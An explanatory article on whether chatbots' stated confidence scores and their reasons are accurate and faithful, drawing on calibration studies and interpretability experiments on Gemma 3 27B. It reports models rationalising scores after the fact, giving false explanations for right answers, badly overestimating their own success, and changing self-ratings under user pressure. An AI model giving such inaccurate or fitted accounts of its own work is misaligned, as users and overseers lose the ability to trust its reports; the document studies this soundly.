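# When language models explain their own scores: are stated reasons for confidence trustworthy?

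## What it means to ask a model to explain its score

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are language models trained to hold a conversation. People often ask a chatbot to do a task and then to say how sure it is of the result or to score it out of 100. The number or phrase the chatbot gives is its stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence". If the number is below full marks, the missing points are a deduction, and the user can ask the chatbot to explain it. The chatbot nearly always gives a reason. This is a self-explanation, an account in the model's own words of its answer or score.

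A model can easily write a fluent reason for almost any score. The reason may report what produced the score, or it may merely fit a score that was produced some other way. The difference matters in practice because a user who reads that points were lost for missing context will supply that context, and will probably trust the remaining points a little more, since a grader that can name a fault seems competent.

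A November 2025 article in Plus Magazine, an online mathematics magazine, reports that ChatGPT named Paris as the capital of France and added "I am completely certain about this". For Equatorial Guinea, it named Malabo with 99% confidence and said it was not fully certain because the country plans to move its capital to Ciudad de la Paz. Researchers collect such scores in large numbers. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled newspaper sentences and gave each label a confidence score, and GPT-5 added notes on its reasoning below the table of scores.

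A simple invented example shows the pattern. A user gives a chatbot 40 single words and asks it to sort them into categories such as animals, tools and feelings. The chatbot sorts them and gives its work 85%. When the user asks why it took 15 points off, it cites "challenges in categorizing words without additional context".

*Automatic Assignment of Semantic Categories by ChatGPT* (Lee, 2024) used a similar task. It had ChatGPT 4.0 predict the semantic categories of basic Japanese nouns and compared the predictions with a published word list that groups words by meaning. With an answer key like that, anyone can check whether the chatbot got 85% of its 40 words right, or 34 words, but there is no answer key for checking the reason it gave.

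### Prompts that request a score and a reason

Researchers also use language models as "LLM judges" to score or rank texts, and their prompts often ask for a reason. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses a judge to score the coherence of word lists grouped by software. The prompt defines coherence as how well the words fit a single, clear category. A list of only citrus fruits scores 100, a list of vehicles that mixes cars, boats and planes scores about 50, and unrelated words score 0. The judge must reply with two labelled fields, "rationale" and then "score". The prompt describes the rationale as an explanation "for your score", although a model that follows the format writes the rationale before the score.

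Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, had a judge model explain some answers before giving them and others afterward. They had sorted sentences from models' written reasoning into categories and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to evaluate those categories. In one prompt, the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits its category, and in another it rates how similar two categories are. In both, it explains its rating before giving the number. In a further prompt, the judge decides whether each sentence belongs to a category, giving a yes-or-no verdict before the explanation.

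Some researchers ask a model for a score but not a reason. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) had a model score how accurately a label describes a group of words, from 0 to 3, or −1 if the words form two groups. If the score is 1 or 2, the model also writes a better label, and if it is −1, the model writes one label for each group. The replacement label is the closest the reply comes to a reason, and it is fairly useful because a reader can check whether it fits the words better than the original did.

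These judges grade material they are given, whereas the chatbot in the word-sorting example grades its own work. The two tasks overlap in practice. Venhoff and colleagues describe their 0-to-10 rating of fit as the model's confidence in an assignment, but their prompt has the model rate how well a sentence matches a description and never mentions the chance of error. A self-score of 85% is ambiguous in the same way. It might be a guess that 34 words are right or a mark for general quality, and a user who doesn't specify which gets no indication of which one the score is.

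### How the number and the reason come to be written

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and a number like 85 takes up one or two. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's messages and its own earlier output, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the process starts again. Tjuatja and Neubig express this for a word that runs from token n to token m:

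P(word) = P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar reads "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

Suppose the chatbot has sorted the words and has written "I would give this". The model might now assign a probability of 0.4 to 85, 0.3 to 90, 0.2 to 80 and the rest to other numbers (the figures are invented). The user sees only the 85, but on another run the same model could write 90 for the same words. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, report that averaging several of ChatGPT's quality scores for a journal article improves the results, apparently because the average draws on these underlying probabilities. A single score is therefore one draw from a distribution. If the user asks why the chatbot took off 15 points and not 10, the true answer may be that 85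 happened to be drawn, but chatbots don't tend to give that reason.

When the user does ask, the text so far contains "85%", and every token of the reason depends on it. Write x for the task and the words, s for the score and r for the reason. If the score comes first,

P(s, r | x) = P(s | x) × P(r | x, s)

and if the reason comes first,

P(r, s | x) = P(r | x) × P(s | x, r).

When the score comes first, the reason cannot have influenced it, because the reason did not exist yet. If we edit the conversation to show 60% instead of 85%, the model will write its reason from P(r | x, 60), justifying a deduction it never made. A complaint about missing context would fit 60% or 95% as well as it fits 85%, so it gives almost no information about the size of the deduction.

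All this makes it possible that the model rationalised, meaning that it wrote a reason to fit a score it had already given, but doesn't prove that it did. The 40 bare words are still in the text when the model writes its reason, so whatever feature of them lowered the score can also shape the reason. Similarly, a teacher who writes the mark before the comment may still describe exactly what was wrong with the essay.

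When a model gives its reason before its score, the reason can influence the score but doesn't necessarily do so. The input alone may determine the score, whatever the reason says. The order tells us which influences are possible, but not which ones affected the score.

The order is further complicated in thinking models, the kind Venhoff and colleagues study, because they are trained to write out step-by-step working before they answer. A score at the top of the visible reply may follow a long stretch of working that the user never sees, and that working may already mention the lack of context. Whether the score or the reason came first therefore has to be judged from the full text, including the hidden working.

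### Whether the score is accurate

A score with a reason attached contains three claims: that the score is accurate, that the reason is true of the task, and that the factor it names produced the score. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Accuracy is the easiest to check, and a model's score can be badly wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a trial in which chatbots had to recognise 20 hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted that it would get 10.03 right on average and got 0.93. Afterwards it estimated that it had got 14.40, which was more than 13 too high, whatever reason it might have given for the estimate.

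Checking the score for one batch of 40 words means comparing 85% with the share the answer key marks as right. To judge a model's stated confidence in general, researchers need many answers, each with its own number. The numbers are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Three measures are common, and they reward different things.

Suppose the chatbot states its confidence in each of ten words from the list separately. It gives five words 90% and gets four of them right. It gives the other five 60% and gets two right.

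*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence, weighted by group size. It is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. Here the gaps are 10 points (90 against 80) and 20 points (60 against 40), and each group holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the average over the ten answers is 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that gives 50% confidence every time scores 0.25.

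*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the confidence scores rank, not on their size, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer ranks higher in 12 of them, ties in 10 and ranks lower in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

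The measures can disagree sharply. If the chatbot attaches 85% to every one of the 40 words and gets 34 right, its expected calibration error is zero, because 34 out of 40 is 85%. But its AUROC is 0.5, because identical scores can't help a reader find the six mistakes.

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports a similar result for ChatGPT and Gemini, which looked for a type of heart attack in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ChatGPT had the better Brier score, 0.230 against Gemini's 0.400. But its average confidence was barely higher when it was right (75.1%) than when it was wrong (72.7%). Gemini's averages were 93.9% and 92.7%. ChatGPT's better score seems to come more from its lower overall confidence than from any ability to recognize its own errors.

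Older models did worse on harder material. In *REBUS* (2024), a benchmark of picture puzzles that stand for words and phrases, Brier scores ranged from 0.242 for GPT-4o to 0.754 for Gemini Pro 1.0. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and was always wrong would score 0.81.

When a model is nearly always right, it is hard to test whether its confidence tracks its correctness. In *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the model took a specialist medical exam and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It got 115 questions right and four wrong. The link between confidence and correctness was not statistically significant (p = 0.0639), but with only four errors, that is weak evidence either way.

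Some scores can't be checked against a simple right answer. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* compared the model's estimates with people's own answers to personality questionnaires and found that the model's stated confidence did not reflect how reliable its estimates were. In one dataset, its stated confidence was high for extraversion and openness, although its estimates of those traits correlated poorly with people's self-reports.

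The three measures behind these results assess only the number, not the reason given for it, so a model with excellent calibration could still make up every explanation.

### Whether the reason is true, and whether it produced the score

A model can give a right answer and a false reason for it. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a puzzle in which the player finds one word that links three others. For "river", "note" and "account", the reply was correctly "bank", but the explanation listed "riverbank, notebook, and bank account", when the word that links "note" to "bank" is "banknote". In one session GPT-3.5 made 10 errors of this kind over 22 puzzles. The models are old and were explaining answers rather than scores, but the errors show that a correct output is little guarantee of a correct explanation.

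The sample reason in the word-sorting example, by contrast, is almost guaranteed to be true. The user supplied bare words, and a word like "seal" belongs with the animals or with the tools depending on the sentence around it. Ambiguity also makes sorting less reliable. When Venhoff and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators, agreement on the category tasks was between 0.45 and 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect, and the disagreements clustered in the ambiguous categories. On well-defined categories, agreement rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. A chatbot that blames a lack of context is therefore describing a real difficulty, but the same reason would be true of nearly any list of bare words, whatever score the chatbot had given.

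Researchers call an explanation plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what actually produced the output. ChatGPT's explanation for its 99% on Malabo is plausible, because a planned move of the capital is a sensible reason for doubt. The move really is planned, but that doesn't make the explanation faithful. ChatGPT expressed no doubt about Paris, where no move is planned, which fits the explanation. However, the two cities also differ in other ways, most obviously in how often they appear in the text that models learn from. It is hard to tell whether the explanation is faithful or only plausible, because ChatGPT might also have given 99% for a rarely mentioned capital with no planned move.

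The usual way to make faithfulness precise is a counterfactual: change the thing the reason names, hold everything else fixed, and the score should move. Since any one score is a draw, the comparison has to use averages over repeated runs. If x is the original input and x′ is the input with the named thing changed, the quantity of interest is

Δ = (average score for x′) − (average score for x).

For the example reason, x′ is the same list with the context supplied, so Δ should be above zero if the reason is faithful. The size of Δ also matters. If the missing context is supposed to explain all 15 points but supplying it recovers only 3, the reason gives a minor cause and omits the main one.

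On this definition, a false reason can still identify the cause of a score. Suppose the chatbot attributes its deduction to a misspelling, "quern", in the list. The spelling is correct, since a quern is a hand mill, but replacing the word with "mill" raises the average score from 85 to 95. The chatbot was wrong about the spelling but right about which word had lowered its score. A reason can also be true of the task without explaining the score. Suppose a chatbot gives a score of 85% and attributes the deduction to a lack of context. It sorts 34 of the 40 words correctly, and the six it gets wrong really are ambiguous. If it would have written 85% for any list, the ambiguity didn't affect the score, even though the score is accurate and the reason is true of the task.

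This definition has two problems. First, we can rarely change one thing in a text while holding everything else fixed. "Mill" is a more common word than "quern", so the higher score might reflect familiarity in general. Second, more than one cause can be sufficient to produce the same score. If the lack of context and a habit of writing 85% would each have been enough to produce the number, removing one of them changes nothing, and the test misses a real cause.

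A positive result shows that the factor the model cites affects its score, but not that the model had access to that fact about itself. It could have given the same reason from general knowledge that isolated words are hard to sort, as could a person who had never seen the score. A user deciding whether to add context can mostly ignore this limitation, since adding context does change the score, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to rely on a model's account of causes that nobody has tested.

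## What chatbots report in ordinary use

Researchers who study how chatbots perform practical tasks usually record the confidence score and pay little attention to the reason given for it. In 2025 and 2026, several teams had ChatGPT and Gemini label text, read medical tests or answer exam questions, and asked for a confidence score each time. Some prompts also asked for an explanation, but the published analyses deal almost entirely with the scores.

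### Labels and diagnoses

In October and November 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled sentences from 31 articles for *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, using codebook categories such as "problem-solving" or "external support". Nearly all of Gemini's confidence scores were 0.90 or 1.00, and only one was lower, at 0.80. GPT-5's scores often fell between 0.80 and 0.90, and the highest was 0.97.

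The two models could be confident about different labels for the same sentence. GPT-5 labelled a sentence in the first article about hospitals calling retired staff back to work as external support, with 0.83 confidence, while Gemini labelled it problem-solving, with 1.00. A sentence can have more than one label, so neither model was necessarily wrong. Across all the articles, though, agreement with the human coder was 0.487 for GPT-5 and 0.507 for Gemini on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.703 between two human coders. The researchers think part of the gap comes from how each coder divided the text into quotations.

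The researchers left GPT-5's notes on its reasoning out of their published table, partly because Gemini wrote none and partly because the notes summarized the codebook. A summary of a category's definition might explain why a sentence got its label, but not why one sentence got 0.82 and another 0.88.

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* has a more reliable answer key, because doctors had already examined the patients' arteries. In February 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each read 36 heart recordings in five separate sessions. The prompt asked for a short technical summary of the recording, then a yes or no on whether an artery was blocked, then a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The summary could have influenced the score because it came first.

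Gemini's median confidence was 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong. Its majority verdict over the five sessions was right for 20 of the 36 recordings, and ChatGPT's for 24. Gemini also gave different verdicts on the same recording in different sessions. The paper's agreement figure (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244) implies that two Gemini readings of the same recording disagreed about a third of the time. If Gemini had been right 95% of the time, at most about a tenth of such pairs would have disagreed.

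The paper doesn't assess whether the technical summaries were accurate, but it cites a 2025 comparison by Lee, Yoo and colleagues that examined the reasoning behind chatbots' ECG diagnoses. The reasoning was completely inaccurate in 54% of Gemini's cases and 58% of ChatGPT's.

### Exam questions and quizzes

Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, put 107 multiple-choice questions to eight chatbots through their public web pages. The prompt asked for an answer, an explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, in that order. It defined a 5 as "stating answer and explanation without doubt", so the rating covered the explanation as well as the answer.

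ChatGPT-5 got 84.1% of the questions right and Gemini 2.5 got 77.6%. The correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.090 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.074 for Gemini 2.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With 107 questions, the true value for ChatGPT-5 could be anywhere between about −0.28 and 0.10, which rules out a strong positive link but not a weak one. If a model nearly always picks 4 or 5 on the five-point confidence scale, there is also little variation to correlate with correctness. The older ChatGPT-4 and the first version of Gemini had slightly positive correlations (0.176 and 0.184), but these weren't statistically significant either. Almomani and colleagues don't report analyzing the explanations.

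Comparing chatbots with people gives a better idea of how much confidence scores could vary. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people 60 general knowledge questions about Japan, then ran GPT-4 on the same questions 87 times in December 2025. A third of the questions offered two choices, a third offered four, and the rest were open-ended. The results describe an old model, from 2023, which the researchers used through a programming interface instead of the chat page.

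The table sets their results beside those from the ECG recordings.

| Who answered | Task | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | ECG recordings | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECG recordings | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | Two choices | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Four choices | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Open-ended | 96% | 85% |
| People | Two choices | 78% | 57% |
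| People | Four choices | 77% | 51% |
| People | Open-ended | 74% | 36% |

People lowered their confidence by 21 to 38 points when they were wrong. When GPT-4 was wrong, it lowered its confidence by 11 points on open-ended questions but raised it on four-choice questions. There is probably very little evidence for that increase, since GPT-4 got 88% of the 20 four-choice questions right and so made only two or three mistakes per run, quite possibly on the same questions each time.

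### Estimates of overall success

A chatbot can also estimate how well it did on a whole batch of work, which is closer to what a user gets by asking for a mark out of 100. In a sketch-guessing test described by Carnegie Mellon University, Gemini raised its estimate of its success after failing on nearly every sketch, whereas people tended to adjust their estimates toward their actual scores. For example, says lead author Trent Cash, people might predict 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16.

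Gemini was an extreme case, since ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did. The team collected its data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Bard (later renamed Gemini) and two Claude models, all now old.

In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, the same team (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) asked chatbots and people to predict American football results, and found a much better match between confidence and accuracy. ChatGPT's average confidence was very close to its accuracy. But neither the chatbots nor the people could tell their good picks from their bad ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness, measured by gamma (0 means no relation), was between 0.05 and 0.24 for all of them. Football results are hard to predict, so these low correlations may be due more to the task than to the chatbots.

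Self-ratings can also change when the user merely asks about them. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a ten-statement psychological questionnaire about coping with problems. The models rated how true each statement was of them from 1 to 4, for a total between 10 and 40, and gave a brief reason. The models completed it both with no prior task and after maths questions, common-sense questions or summarising. The researchers then asked questions such as "Are you sure?" until the model said it was certain.

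Most models kept their ratings. When models did revise them, the total fell by an average of 1.3 points. Gemma 3 27B's total fell from 21 to 10, the lowest possible, after three follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed doubt in several sessions but didn't change its ratings.

These changes weren't just random variation, since 95% of the individual ratings were identical when the researchers repeated the questionnaire three times. The follow-up questions also contained no new information about the model's work. Jackson and colleagues warn that a lower rating may reflect deference to the user rather than a better estimate. Asking "why only 85%?" may apply the same sort of pressure, and the chatbot could reply with a lower score as well as a reason.

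### Kinds of stated reason, and which of them a user can test

Some reasons in these records are about the item, such as an ambiguous word or missing context. Others are about the model's general limits, and a few describe a procedure the model claims to have followed. All three kinds appear in Freiberger's conversation with the free version of ChatGPT-5 about the capital of Equatorial Guinea, reported in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (2025).

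The reason ChatGPT gave for its 99%, the planned move of the capital to Ciudad de la Paz, was mainly about the question. The reason was also true, and Equatorial Guinea officially announced the change in January 2026, seven weeks after the article appeared. But ChatGPT would have had information about the plan whether or not it affected the score, and the plan is the obvious thing to mention when someone asks why an answer about Malabo might be wrong.

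Reasons about the item are the easiest to test, because the user can change the item, in this case by asking about other capitals. Indonesia also plans to move its capital, but Jakarta is far better known than Malabo. Moroni, the capital of the Comoros, is obscure but isn't due to be replaced. If planned moves lower the score, ChatGPT should be slightly unsure about Jakarta and certain about Moroni. If obscurity lowers it, the results should be reversed. Because the difference is only one point, the user would have to repeat each question many times.

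Freiberger guesses that ChatGPT's mention of Ciudad de la Paz, the new capital, did reflect its internal probabilities, with the city a distant second to Malabo. But she also describes research that gives some reason for doubt. Sinead Williamson of Apple and colleagues tested whether 20 models could summarise the range of answers they might give, and found that the summaries mentioned "arbitrary possibilities" rather than the ones the models favoured.

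ChatGPT also said the move might already have happened without its noticing, which could be true of any fact that changes. Because a general limit like this applies to every item, it might explain why a model never gives 100%, but it can't explain why one item gets 95% and another 70%. A user can therefore check whether the model deducts the same amount each time it cites the same limit.

Qwen3-30B, one of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested, fails this check. With no prior task, it gave itself the minimum total of 10 and rejected the idea that a language model makes an effort. After three maths questions, it gave itself 30. Answering those questions didn't make it any more capable of human effort, so its inability to make such an effort can't fully explain the 10, though it may be part of the reason. The training that leads a model to deny having human traits probably also leads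 it to disagree with statements about effort and coping.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated reason is harder to judge. The model described itself as reliant on user input and gave itself 18 in all four conditions. That reason could explain why the score didn't change, but so could any other permanent fact about the model.

Freiberger also asked ChatGPT how it had arrived at 99%. She had assumed that the number came directly from internal probabilities, but ChatGPT replied that it was instead a qualitative estimate based on "reasoning". When she pressed it, ChatGPT agreed that this reasoning also rested on statistical patterns. The conversation can't confirm either statement. ChatGPT could have written the same account from general descriptions of how language models work, and would probably have given much the same one for a different score.

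A chatbot's explanation of its score is easier to test if it describes steps with effects the user can check. If a chatbot says that it took off five points for each of three doubtful words, the user can ask which three, then add two more words that are just as doubtful. The deduction should rise from 15 to 25 points. If it stays at 15, the chatbot wasn't following the rule it described. A vague claim such as "I weighed my overall certainty" doesn't predict anything the user could check in the chat window.

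### What a flat score suggests

A score that barely differs between right and wrong answers is weak evidence that the model assessed each item. If ambiguity lowers the score, wrong answers should usually score lower, because ambiguous items tend to cause more mistakes. On the ECG recordings, ChatGPT's scores fell short of full confidence by an average of 24.9 points when it was right and 27.3 when it was wrong, so the average deduction for right readings was about nine-tenths of that for wrong ones. If ChatGPT attributed a 27-point deduction to an unclear trace, the explanation would be hard to believe unless the traces it read correctly were nearly as unclear.

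A chatbot's stated reason for its confidence may be accurate even if its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 words in the sorting task are ambiguous, and the chatbot gives each of them 75% and each clear word 95%. It sorts 17 of the ambiguous words correctly because the answer key happens to use their most common meanings. It also sorts 17 of the clear words correctly and misses three because they are rare. Its average confidence is then 85% for both right and wrong answers. But it scored each ambiguous word 20 points lower because of the ambiguity, so it would be correct to give ambiguity as its reason.

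A flat score is therefore stronger evidence against a stated reason when the problem cited is more closely associated with mistakes. On many tasks, that association probably exists. When Lee had ChatGPT 4.0 categorise Japanese nouns, the mistakes were concentrated among nouns for agents and activities. If a chatbot gives those nouns the same confidence as all the others, its scores don't reflect whatever makes them hard to categorise.

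A better test would compare the scores with a separate measure of ambiguity, which the ECG data could provide because ten physicians read every recording. If the chatbots were responding to unclear traces, their confidence should fall on the recordings the physicians disagreed on, whether or not the chatbots read those recordings correctly.

Scores that hardly vary are a bigger problem for a stated reason, because they can reflect few differences between items. Gemini's scores for its newspaper labels come close to this, although even two values can mark one distinction. Gemini might have used 1.00 for clear sentences and 0.90 for doubtful ones.

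Averages can also make scores look less informative than they are. On two-choice questions, GPT-4's average confidence was only 5 points higher when it was right, compared with 21 points for people. Yet its AUROC was 0.73, about the same as the 0.70 for people, because its scores were so tightly bunched that even a small drop in confidence meant an error was more likely.

The 2.4-point difference for ChatGPT on the ECG recordings, which was statistically significant (p = 0.002), may hide a similar effect. If the test pooled all 180 readings, the result implies an AUROC of roughly 0.64, which is better than chance but of little use to someone looking at a single score of 73%.

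*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* also reports a figure of 0.81 for how well ChatGPT separated blocked arteries from open ones. This figure is compatible with flat confidence scores. The researchers counted a "yes" at 75% confidence as 0.75 and a "no" at 75% as 0.25, then averaged the five sessions. A chatbot that wrote 75% every time could therefore still do well on this measure if its yes and no answers were good.

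How much confidence scores vary with difficulty also depends on how researchers ask for them. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposes asking for the confidence score first and the answer separately. On two large sets of exam questions, this reduced overconfidence and made the scores more sensitive to difficulty. A model that gives flat scores with one prompt may therefore distinguish easy items from hard ones with another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the evidence as a whole that high confidence usually, but not always, goes with correct answers in both people and language models.

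A flat score gives a user good reason to doubt that a deduction indicates a mistake, but weaker reason to doubt that the named feature affected the score.

### Why records can't identify the cause

Even if a score tracked ambiguity perfectly, that wouldn't establish that ambiguity was the cause. Ambiguous words may also be short, common or unusually spelled, and any of these could affect the score. A record contains only the score the model gave the original item, not the score it would have given if one feature had been different. Collecting more records would allow a more precise estimate of the association, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

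During the newspaper coding, GPT-5 was labelling too many sentences, so the researchers told it to "only code when you think it is necessary", without mentioning confidence. For the remaining articles, GPT-5 listed only sentences with a score of 0.80 or higher. This change is hard to interpret. GPT-5 may have dropped the labels it was less sure of, which would mean that the scores reflected some assessment of each sentence. Or it may have kept some of the same doubtful labels and given them higher scores, since a "necessary" label ought to have a high score. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to give GPT-5 the same sentences with and without the instruction, several times each, and compare each sentence's scores.

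## Where the number comes from

To check whether a chatbot's stated reason is the cause of its score, we need to know what the cause is. Researchers have looked for it by changing the prompt to see whether the score changes, and by altering the computation inside models whose internals they can inspect. Most of these experiments study the confidence a model states in a single short answer, not a mark out of 100 for a batch of work.

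### Wording, scales and habits with numbers

If stated confidence reflected only the model's assessment of its answer, rewording the request would hardly change it. Recent large models come fairly close to this. *Look It Up* (2025) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answer 100 queries and rate their confidence from 0 to 1 under two wordings with the same meaning. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found fairly stable scores. Its robustness measure averaged 0.986 across rewordings of the request for an answer and 0.913 across rewordings of the request for confidence. Scores from models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable.

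However, a correlation doesn't show a uniform shift. If the second wording lowered every score by ten points, the correlation would still be 1. But if a user saw 75% instead of 85% and asked why the score wasn't higher, part of the reason would be the wording.

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) keeps a multiple-choice question and its answer the same, but presents the answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) summarises the result: a chat model states more confidence in its own answer than in the same answer from the user. Because the answer is identical in both versions, its content can't explain the difference. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* also cites Seo and colleagues (2026), who found that stated confidence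 can be largely independent of the answer the model is rating.

The choice of scale also affects the score. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models from several families use only a few of the values a scale offers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative scores than the usual 0 to 100. A user who asks why a chatbot gave a score of 85 rather than 87 may be asking about a distinction the chatbot never makes, because it rarely writes 87.

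Particular numbers and positions also influence models in simpler tasks. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, measured the probabilities 12 models gave to the next word in sentences such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. Red should get 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. GPT-4o mini often favoured whichever colour came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. The results were also affected by how often numbers appear in training text, where those ending in 5 are more common than those ending in 7.

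Lovering and colleagues didn't study stated confidence, but a confidence score is also a number that the model picks from a set of probabilities, so the same tendencies probably affect it. For example, a model might give a score of 85 partly because people often write that number.

### How much token probability explains

The score may be the probability the model assigned to its answer, as Freiberger assumed when she asked ChatGPT about its 99%. Pawitan and Holmes tested this in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), using GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old models. Their questions had one-word answers, so they could compare each score with a single token probability.

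On 250 questions about whether an argument was valid, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo stated a confidence of 100 for every answer, so their scores couldn't vary with the token probability. On 187 questions about causes, the median token probability was 0.9770 when GPT-4o stated a confidence of 95 or more, and 0.9999 when it stated less. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo were 0.9966 and 0.9998. If Pawitan and Holmes printed these in the right order, the models stated slightly lower confidence in answers with higher token probabilities. All four medians are close to 1, though, so this may not mean much.

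Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They summarised the token probabilities of each answer in six ways, including the average, the lowest, and the probabilities of the first and last tokens. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, so stated confidence is not a simple readout of token probability, at least in this model.

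### Computed on request or stored in advance

Kumaran and colleagues tested two hypotheses about when the model computes its confidence. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model computes it from the question and answer only when it has to write the number. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model has already assessed the answer by the time it finishes processing it, and retrieves the stored result when asked for the number.

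A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token's activations after the final layer determine what the model writes next.

The prompt first told the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given earlier. The question and answer followed, then a line break, then a list of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then wrote one of the phrases. Most of the questions came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and most answers were only a few tokens long.

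The line break after the answer matters most. Activations there can't depend on the request for confidence, because the request comes later and attention only works backward. If they contain a confidence signal that affects the final phrase, the model formed that signal before it processed the request. The team compared this position with the final colon and, as a control, with the token just after the line break.

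In the main experiments, the prompt told the model to write "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION", so the model wrote no reasons before its confidence that could have affected it, and none after. The researchers did this to make the computation easier to trace. They also point out that many automatic grading systems skip written reasoning to save money.

One weakness of the setup is that the opening line mentions an answer the model gave earlier, which could lead the model to assess that answer before it is asked for its confidence. The model was also rereading its answer rather than writing it. Rereading produces the same activations as writing if the preceding text is the same, but Gemma originally wrote these answers after instructions about confidence. The results are therefore weaker evidence about chats in which nothing before the answer hints at an evaluation.

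### Interventions on the stored signal

*Steering* adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations and checks whether the output changes in the expected direction. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

v = (average for high confidence) − (average for low confidence)

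They then added a multiple of v to the activations r on new questions:

r′ = r + αv

A positive α should raise the stated confidence, and a negative one should lower it. All 50 answers were correct, so v represents the difference between high and low stated confidence, not between right and wrong answers.

Steering at the line break both raised and lowered the confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the control token or at the position just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token. The layer order is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and later travels to the colon.

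*Patching* tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a damaged output. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which left the model with nothing meaningful to assess, and its confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this was inevitable because the model produces its output directly from that position.

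The 24.3% recovery shows that the line break holds part of the signal and that most of the effect depends on other positions or layers. Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial recovery because the damaged answer was still affecting the rest of the computation.

*Noising* instead tests whether the model needs the information at a position. The team replaced the activations at that position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever was specific to the current answer. Noising the line break partly disrupted the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layer 25, as did noising the colon after layer 30. Noising the control token had no effect.

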